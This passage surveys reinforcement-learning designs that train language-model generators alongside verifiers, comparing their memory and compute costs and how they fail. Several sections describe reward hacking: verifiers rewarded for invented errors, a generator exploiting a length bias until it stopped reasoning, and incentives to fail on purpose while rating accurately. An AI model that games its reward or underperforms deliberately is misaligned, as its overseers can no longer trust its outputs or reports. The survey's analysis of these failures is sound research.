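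The other way to save memory is to use a smaller verifier. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, verifiers of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average scores of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 on six mathematics benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter verifier with a reference model of the same size would reduce the total to 166 GB, apparently with little loss of accuracy. The main version of the Generative Adversarial Reasoner uses a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which adds only 24 GB to the generator's 112 GB.

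PPO's extra network for predicting the expected reward would take another 112 GB at this size. Cui and colleagues found no improvement from this network in their experiments, where PPO averaged 35.8% and REINFORCE, a simpler method without it, averaged 36.0%. They suggest dropping the network to offset the resources the verifier uses.

These totals don't all have to fit on the graphics processors (GPUs) at once. While PRIME updates its verifier, it moves the generator and the other components to the computer's ordinary memory, so the verifier requires no extra GPU memory. Other designs that update their models in turn could do the same, but moving the data would take time.

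### Verifier work for each group of answers

Suppose the generator writes eight answers to a question. The table counts the texts that the verifier must write to score them during training.

| Design | Texts written | How the count arises |
|---|---|---|
| RL^V | 0 | The scores serve only at test time |
| PRIME | 0 | The verifier and the reference each read every answer |
| URPO | 1 | One prompt contains all eight answers |
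| *RL Tango* | 8 | One judgment per answer |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | 24 | Three scores per answer |
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | 160 | One judgment per slice, with 20 slices per answer |
| *Soft-SVeRL* | 256 | Four checklist items with eight votes each |

RL^V still has to train on the judging prompts, so it computes an additional loss for each answer. URPO needs only one ranking, but the prompt for it grows with the number of answers, and the model also writes a group of judgments for every ranking prompt in its training data. *RL Tango* needs more than the eight judgments shown, because a verifier update follows every third generator update. With groups of eight, each verifier update requires one more solution and eight more judgments per question, which averages to three extra texts per group.

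Self-rewarding designs vary widely in how much computation they use to score answers. A majority vote requires no judgments. Meta-Rewarding writes up to 187 texts to score seven answers, and most of those texts are comparisons between judgments. In self-play, writing the questions may take much of the computation, even when Python checks the answers.

The number of texts is only a rough measure of time. PRIME's verifier is relatively fast because a model can read all the tokens of a finished answer at once but must write its own tokens one after another. Cui and colleagues report that a typical step takes 282 seconds for writing answers, 157 for updating the generator and 151 for the verifier. With a model that writes longer answers, writing takes up more of each step, and PRIME's extra time falls from 28% to about 18%. In their tests, scoring the answers again after each verifier update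 made the scores more accurate but left the generator's training reward about the same, so the second pass seems not to be worth the extra computation.

Limiting the length of written judgments can greatly reduce the computation they need. The verifier in the Generative Adversarial Reasoner gives a brief analysis, then its verdict, then a rationale, and the software stops it after 128 tokens. The limit mostly cuts the rationale, which training doesn't need. Liu and colleagues report that training took 16 hours with an answer key alone, 19 with the limited verifier and 43 with an unlimited one. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 61.3% with the limit and 60.8% without it.

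With eight votes per item, a four-item checklist requires 256 judgments per group, and most checklists in *Soft-SVeRL* have five to eight items, which require 320 to 512. *Soft-SVeRL* suggests that self-verification can reduce the resources needed for training because it avoids calls to a separate model. It does save memory, since the separate 20-billion-parameter verifier takes another 40 GB, but it is doubtful that it saves computation. The separate verifier judges each item once, so four items require only 32 judgments. If the work per judgment is proportional to the number of parameters, 256 judgments by a 7-billion-parameter model take 2.8 times as much work as 32 by the larger one. Even with three votes per item, the two take about the same amount of work. Self-verification could still take less computation if the separate verifier reasons at length before answering, and its settings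 allowed up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning.

### When a training step is not a fair unit

*RL Tango* needed 60 generator steps to match 200 steps of plain GRPO, but that figure excludes the text the verifier generates. The table roughly counts all generated texts, including those from the first 40 steps, when only the verifier is trained. Each generator step uses 256 questions and each verifier step uses 256 solutions, with five samples per question or solution.

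| | Plain GRPO, 200 steps | RL Tango, 60 steps | RL Tango, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions written | 256,000 | 92,000 | 283,000 |
| Judgments written | 0 | 154,000 | 393,000 |
| All texts written | 256,000 | 246,000 | 676,000 |
| Texts used for updates | 256,000 | 154,000 | 393,000 |

By this count, the 60-step run generates only 4% fewer texts than plain GRPO. That saving disappears if judgments are on average more than about 7% longer than solutions, and in the full example that *RL Tango* prints, the judgment is clearly longer. The run still needs less computation for updates, because it trains on 40% fewer texts.

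The main results in *RL Tango* compare co-training with plain GRPO after 200 generator steps each. By then the co-trained generator and verifier had written about 2.6 times as many texts as plain GRPO. With the same number of texts, plain GRPO could have trained for more than 500 steps or sampled 13 solutions per question. It might still have scored lower, but the comparison doesn't show how much of *RL Tango*'s nine-point lead in mathematics came from the verifier and how much from extra computation.

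PRIME's efficiency claim is stronger because it covers time as well as steps. Its test scores come from runs with equal numbers of steps, which gave PRIME more time than the baseline, but its lead in the longer runs suggests that the baseline would still have scored lower with a few more steps.

PRIME also compares well with VinePPO, a more direct way to get step-level guidance. VinePPO estimates how well a solution is going by sampling continuations from intermediate points, which requires generating a lot of text. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model for 96 steps with each method on the same eight GPUs. VinePPO took 13.9 hours and reached 18.4% on the validation problems, while PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached 18.8%.

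A comparison with DeepScaleR, another group's training project, is less conclusive. PRIME used 447 GPU-hours to reach about the same training accuracy as DeepScaleR's first stage, which used roughly 600. But the two used different GPUs, Cui and colleagues had to estimate DeepScaleR's training curve from a published figure, and DeepScaleR's model scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 (33.9% against 32.1%).

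The Generative Adversarial Reasoner scored 5.0 points higher on AIME 2024 than a model trained with the answer key alone, but it trained for three hours longer, so this comparison isn't matched either. In a second experiment, the generator stopped after three slices of reasoning, without reaching an answer, and the verifier's scores were its only reward. It scored 57.7% after 6 hours of training, against 56.3% after 16 hours with the answer key, so extra training time doesn't explain the small gain. The method also needs no answer key at this stage, though Liu and colleagues had already used a commercial model to label slices for the verifier.

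Two of the single-model designs come closest to a matched comparison. Sareen and colleagues trained RL^V and its baselines for the same amount of time, so longer training doesn't explain RL^V's better results. V1 kept the number of texts per problem equal, though not necessarily their length, and its co-trained model still wrote better programs.

### Which designs leave a usable verifier

After training, the gradients and optimiser data are no longer needed, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB. A model trained in both roles can answer and judge within that memory. The pair from *RL Tango* needs 28 GB, or 14 GB if only the generator is kept. An implicit verifier again needs the most memory, because computing a log-ratio requires both the verifier and its reference model. Keeping both alongside PRIME's generator would take 42 GB.

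A verifier is worth keeping only if it reduces the number of answers the generator has to write. Sareen and colleagues report that RL^V makes sampling 8 to 32 times more efficient. If the baseline needed 256 solutions per problem to reach a given accuracy, RL^V would need between 8 and 32. The baseline and RL^V both have to read each solution once to score it, so scoring doesn't cancel the advantage, though a plain majority vote would avoid that reading. Training happens once, while the verifier saves computation on every question, so it helps most in a system that will answer many questions with many samples each and saves nothing in one that writes a single answer per question.

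RL^V's verifier can also control how long the model reasons. The model first writes solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. If confidence in the winning answer is below a set threshold, the model tries again with up to 2,048 tokens and then 4,096. Easy questions therefore use less computation, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily as the threshold allowed longer solutions.

Other trained verifiers are less convenient to reuse:

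- Cooper's verifier compares an answer with a reference answer, so it can't judge a question whose answer nobody knows.
- *Soft-SVeRL* needs a checklist for each request. In the experiments, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists before training, so new requests would require another model or a further role for the same one.
- URPO learned to put answers in the right order. Its scores can pick the best of several answers but may not show whether the best one is good enough.
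- The verifier in the Generative Adversarial Reasoner would add only 3 GB, but it judges slices, and Liu and colleagues use the generator alone after training.

Systems that learn from majority votes or from Python's output may have no trained verifier to store. If the generator is already trained, another option is the small add-on described earlier for diffusion language models, which would add only about 0.14 GB of weights here.

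## Designs that fit more than one category

DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) fits three of the five categories at different points in its training. It writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, so its reward comes from a learned verifier instead of an answer key.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the meta-verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound reasoning with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier learns by reinforcement learning to list the errors in a proof and then give it a score s′. If the output has the right format, the reward is

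1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score. Suppose a proof deserves 0. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an invented error earns as much as one that finds the real error. The verifier in *RL Tango* could also earn full reward for correctness with faulty reasons.

To prevent this, mathematicians also scored some of the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those scores. The meta-verifier rates an analysis by checking whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score the verifier gave the proof. The verifier's reward is multiplied by this rating, so an invented error can reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. But those ratings came from the meta-verifier, which was also used to compute the reward,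 so some of the rise could be reward hacking.

A meta-verifier can examine only the errors that the verifier reports, so it doesn't help with errors the verifier misses. *AdvancedMathBench* handles reported and missed errors separately. It uses a meta-verifier's rating as the reward for training a 35-billion-parameter proof verifier, then accepts a proof only if all eight independent checks accept it. The project doesn't train a generator against the verifier, so it isn't co-training.

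### A reward for accurate self-assessment

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator writes a proof and then an assessment of it. Without training for this, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. If the format is right, its reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the meta-verification rating of the assessment. If m is 1, a correct proof that the generator rates as correct receives a reward of 1, while a worthless proof receives 0.24 if the generator scores it 0 and no reward if the generator scores it 1.

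The unequal weights also reduce the incentive to fail on purpose, a problem Qiu and colleagues encountered when they simply added the rewards for answering and rating. In the earlier example, where the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly and a 70% chance of rating correctly, a real attempt now earns about 0.32 on average if m is 1, while deliberate failure with an accurate rating earns 0.24.

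### Two models within a round, one across rounds

Each round trains the verifier first, then trains the generator starting from the verifier's weights. While the generator trains, there are two sets of weights, and the generator's reward uses the verifier's scores, as in a two-model design.

Across rounds, the system looks like one model in two roles. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines the generating and verifying abilities from the previous round. Shao and colleagues make this checkpoint by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on sampled outputs that pass a filter. The two roles therefore have separate weights for no more than a round, and the final generator does both jobs without a separate verifier.

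The source of the labels changes too. At first, mathematicians scored the proofs, later with the help of the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds, software assigned all the new labels:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports errors, the model writes several meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label.
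4. If no analysis reports a valid error, the label is 1. The software discards the remaining unclear cases or leaves them for experts.

Repeating the analysis helps catch errors that the verifier finds only occasionally. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding an error, 32 independent analyses find it at least once 97% of the time. But an error that the verifier never finds gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. By the end, the system is partly self-labelled, although it learned to verify and meta-verify from expert scores.

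Mathematicians judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

These results required a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in all, before up to 16 rounds of refinement. The scores measure the complete system and don't separate the contributions of verifier retraining, automatic labeling and search.

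### PPO's value function as a verifier

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained an evaluator, called a value function, alongside the policy. This design is older than the names of any of the families in this report. When PPO is used to train a language model, the value function takes the question and the answer so far and predicts the reward that the finished answer will receive. It is trained on the actual rewards.

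A policy and its value function can have separate weights, as in the simulated robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, or share a network that trains on both losses. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a trade-off between transfer and interference that later also appeared with generators and verifiers.

In its usual role, the value function is a baseline. The software subtracts its prediction from the reward to get the advantage. Take the running example, in which the generator answers 408 in 40% of its attempts and 398 in the rest. Raising the raw score of 408 by a small amount raises that answer's log-probability by 0.6 times the amount and lowers that of 398 by 0.4 times. With an answer key and a baseline b, the average push towards 408 is

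0.4 × (1 − b) × 0.6 + 0.6 × (0 − b) × (−0.4) = 0.24

The baseline cancels out, so even a badly wrong value function doesn't change the average direction of training. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, make this point in general terms and contrast it with methods that optimise the policy against the value function, where a wrong estimate can produce a bad policy that never explores enough to correct the estimate. In the example, if the value function replaced the answer key and gave 408 a score of 0.3 and 398 a score of 0.9, the push would be −0.144, towards the wrong answer.

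Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that value functions resist reward hacking better than process rewards do. Their reasoning is exact only when the advantage is the final reward minus the baseline. PPO can also include the value function's later predictions in the advantage, and errors in those predictions then affect the average update.

The same network can become a verifier without any change to its weights. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept PPO's value function after training and used it to search over possible next tokens. This raised the success rate in continuing a text with a given sentiment by 34 percentage points for positive sentiment and 26 for negative. Using the value function to pick the best of 50 finished texts gained little, which suggests that it was mainly useful for judging unfinished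 text.

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen value function as the only reward. The value function had already been trained on about 560,000 solutions marked with an answer key. It ranked right solutions above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.96, but part of that came from recognising hard problems. Among solutions to the same problem, the AUC was about 0.84.

The value function also gave longer solutions lower scores, even among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome. A generator rewarded with the raw score exploited this and stopped reasoning. Li and colleagues then corrected the score for length and used a threshold to convert it to 1 or 0. Over about 300 steps, a generator trained on this reward matched one trained with the answer key. With the length correction but no threshold, the generator at first did better than with the answer key, then lost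 the gain. The threshold removes much of the incentive to exploit the score, because raising a score that is already above it doesn't increase the reward.

However, a value function is unreliable for judging single steps. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the value function's predictions didn't fall at the step containing an error, because it learns to predict the final outcome and not whether the current step is right. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports a related problem called "value flattening", in which the predictions distinguish one answer from another but miss changes within an answer.

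### Two verifiers in one set of weights

A self-rewarding model trained with DPO contains two verifiers: the written judge that picks the training pairs, and the log-ratio between the trained model and its reference, which exists even if no one calculates it. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the two during three rounds of self-rewarding with Mistral-7B. The verifiers disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

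One reason is that the written judge was hardly better than guessing, with about half its answers right on RewardBench. A judge that guesses will disagree with any other judge on half the pairs. The log-ratio was more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues used it to choose the training pairs, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 14.2% after three rounds, compared with 10.7% with the written judge.

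The proposed remedy, SCIR, adds a loss that brings the two verifiers' predictions closer together when at least one of them is confident, and applies DPO only to pairs on which they agree. The win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% when a separate reward model chose the pairs. On RewardBench, pairs on which the verifiers agreed were also more often labelled correctly.

Agreement between the two verifiers is weaker evidence when they have been trained to agree, because both can adopt the same error. The consistency loss isn't the only source of the improvement. A run that left it out of the third round still reached 22.7%, although that run started from a model that had trained with the loss for two rounds.

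SCIR is self-rewarding because the model labels its own answers, and it uses an implicit verifier because half of the judgment is a log-ratio. It was designed to fix disagreement between the two halves of the judgment, which would be hidden if SCIR were placed in only one category.

### One base, two adapters

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) uses adapters to run PPO on an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. The generator and the value function have separate adapters on the same frozen base, and the base with its adapters switched off serves as the reference model for the KL penalty.

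Sharing one frozen base between two adapters saves a lot of memory. With a 7-billion-parameter base and adapters 1% of its size, the base takes 14 GB and training each adapter takes about 1.1 GB. The total is about 16 GB, compared with 224 GB for two fully trained models.

The two roles share almost all their parameters, but updating one role's adapter doesn't change the other role's outputs, so their weights are separate as far as training is concerned. The design can therefore be treated as one model in two roles when estimating costs, but as two models when assessing whether the verifier might become more lenient.

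*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* suggests that the second reader's view better predicts failure. Its trained adapters also sat on a frozen base, and its "frozen" judge was the base without the generator's adapter. Only the judge that used the adapter became worse at ranking images, so the damage came from sharing the small trained part rather than the much larger frozen one.

### Fifteen systems on the five choices

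*UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) is particularly hard to place in one category. It trains three copies of a model with separate weights. One copy writes tasks, one solves them using Python, and one writes small Python programs that check the solutions. A checking program earns reward for accepting the solver's original solutions and rejecting versions that the software has deliberately altered. The solver's reward is the share of checking programs that accept its solution.

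*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCER, in which one model solves problems and also writes criteria for good reasoning. A separate frozen model checks whether each solution meets the criteria. A criterion counts only if meeting it correlates with getting the right answer.

The table also includes Agent0, which Liao and colleagues use for comparison. Agent0 trains a task-setter and a solver, and the solver learns from majority votes. In the table, "key" means an answer key or tests.

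| System | Weights | Source of labels | Form of judgment | Judgment in generator's reward? | What the second role is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL Tango | Separate | Key | Written verdicts | Yes, with key | Matching the key |
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | Separate | Key and origin of text | Written verdicts | Yes, with key | Matching the key and spotting the generator's text |
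| PRIME | Separate | Key | Log-ratio | Yes, with key | Matching the key |
| PPO's value function | Either | Actual rewards | Number from output layer | No, baseline only | Predicting the reward |
| RL^V | Shared | Key | Probability of "Yes" | No | Matching the key |
| URPO | Shared | Existing rankings | Written scores | Yes, on open-ended requests | Matching the rankings |
| RLCER | Shared, plus frozen judge | Key | Written criteria | Yes, with key | Criteria that predict right answers |
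| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Shared | Human rankings, then none | Written scores | Yes | Nothing after the first round |
| SCIR | Shared | Its two verifiers | Written choice and log-ratio | Yes | Agreement between the verifiers |
| CoVerRL | Shared | Majority vote | Written verdicts | Yes, as a filter | Matching the vote |
| SPIN | Verifier becomes next generator | Origin of text | Log-ratio | Yes | Telling data from the model's answers |
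| Absolute Zero | Shared | Python | Program output | Yes | Tasks that are rarely solved |
| Agent0 | Separate | Majority vote | Vote | Yes | Tasks that divide the solver's answers and need tools |
| UnifiedPlayers | Separate | Original or altered solution | Python programs | Yes | Accepting originals, rejecting altered copies |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Separate within a round, merged between rounds | Experts, then automatic | Written analysis and score | Yes | Right scores and real errors |

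UnifiedPlayers fits the definitions of three families because it trains separate models, uses no outside labels, and bases each role's reward on the other roles. Of the three labels, "self-rewarding" is the most useful warning, because a checking program earns credit for accepting the solver's work whether or not it is right. If the solver answers 398 and the altered copy of its work has 399, a program that accepts the first and rejects the second gets full credit for both decisions, even if 398 is wrong.

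Liao and colleagues report that their checking programs are 84.2% accurate on altered solutions, but this figure doesn't measure how often the programs catch the solver's own mistakes. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 56.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.7% for Agent0.

RLCER's category depends on which part counts as the verifier. If it is the role that writes the criteria, RLCER is one model in two roles, trained on outside labels. If it is the model that gives the verdicts, the verifier is frozen and only its instructions change. The first reading explains more. Suppose only one of five solutions, a wrong one, ends with a confident remark about double-checking. A criterion that rewards such remarks would correlate negatively with correctness, so RLCER would discard it even though its judge never learns. Sheng and colleagues describe the criteria as "self-evolving"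 and as needing no human annotation, but RLCER uses an answer key to decide which ones count.

SPIN can be classed as self-play because of its incentives, or as an implicit-verifier design because of its log-ratio. CoVerRL is better described as a closed loop, although its reward formula alone suggests an open one. The rewards come from the vote, but the verifier's verdicts determine which questions the generator trains on, and therefore which answers training reinforces.

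### Whether the names or the choices predict failure

The case for family names is that failures usually depend on several design choices together. In *Soft-SVeRL*, training collapsed when one model filled both roles with shared weights, supplied the generator's reward and had no outside labels to keep its judgments accurate. RL^V and URPO also share weights, but RL^V keeps the verifier's scores out of the reward, and URPO also trains on existing rankings. Neither showed that collapse in its main experiments, so "shared weights" alone would be a misleading warning. "Self-rewarding" describes more of that combination in one word. "Self-play" is also a useful reminder to check whether one player has become too strong for the other, which is easy to miss when looking only at the verifier.

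The case for describing designs by their choices rests on experiments in which changing one choice within a family produced differences that the family name would not have predicted. In the image generator, the judge's ability to rank images depended on whether it used the trained adapter. Li and colleagues' value function was harmless as a baseline, but when its raw score became the reward, the generator stopped reasoning. Adding a threshold to the length-corrected score then kept the generator from drifting. URPO's judging was much worse without the existing rankings.

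Systems in different categories can also fail in the same way. CoVerRL is self-rewarding and Agent0 is self-play, but both train on majority votes, so either can learn a mistake that most of its samples share. Absolute Zero is also self-play, but it avoids this failure because it checks answers by running Python instead of taking a vote.

The choices are therefore the better guide if they are considered together. They still leave out how often training updates the verifier, and that frequency may help explain why Cooper avoided reward hacking and the retrained counselling model didn't.

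These categories are most useful for a system like DeepSeekMath-V2, whose risks change during training. While the generator trains against a fixed verifier, it may learn to write proofs with errors that the verifier overlooks. In the early rounds, expert scores can teach the verifier to catch these errors when it next trains. In the last two rounds, the automatic labels can mark the flawed proofs as correct, so finding the mistakes requires examining proofs that passed every check.
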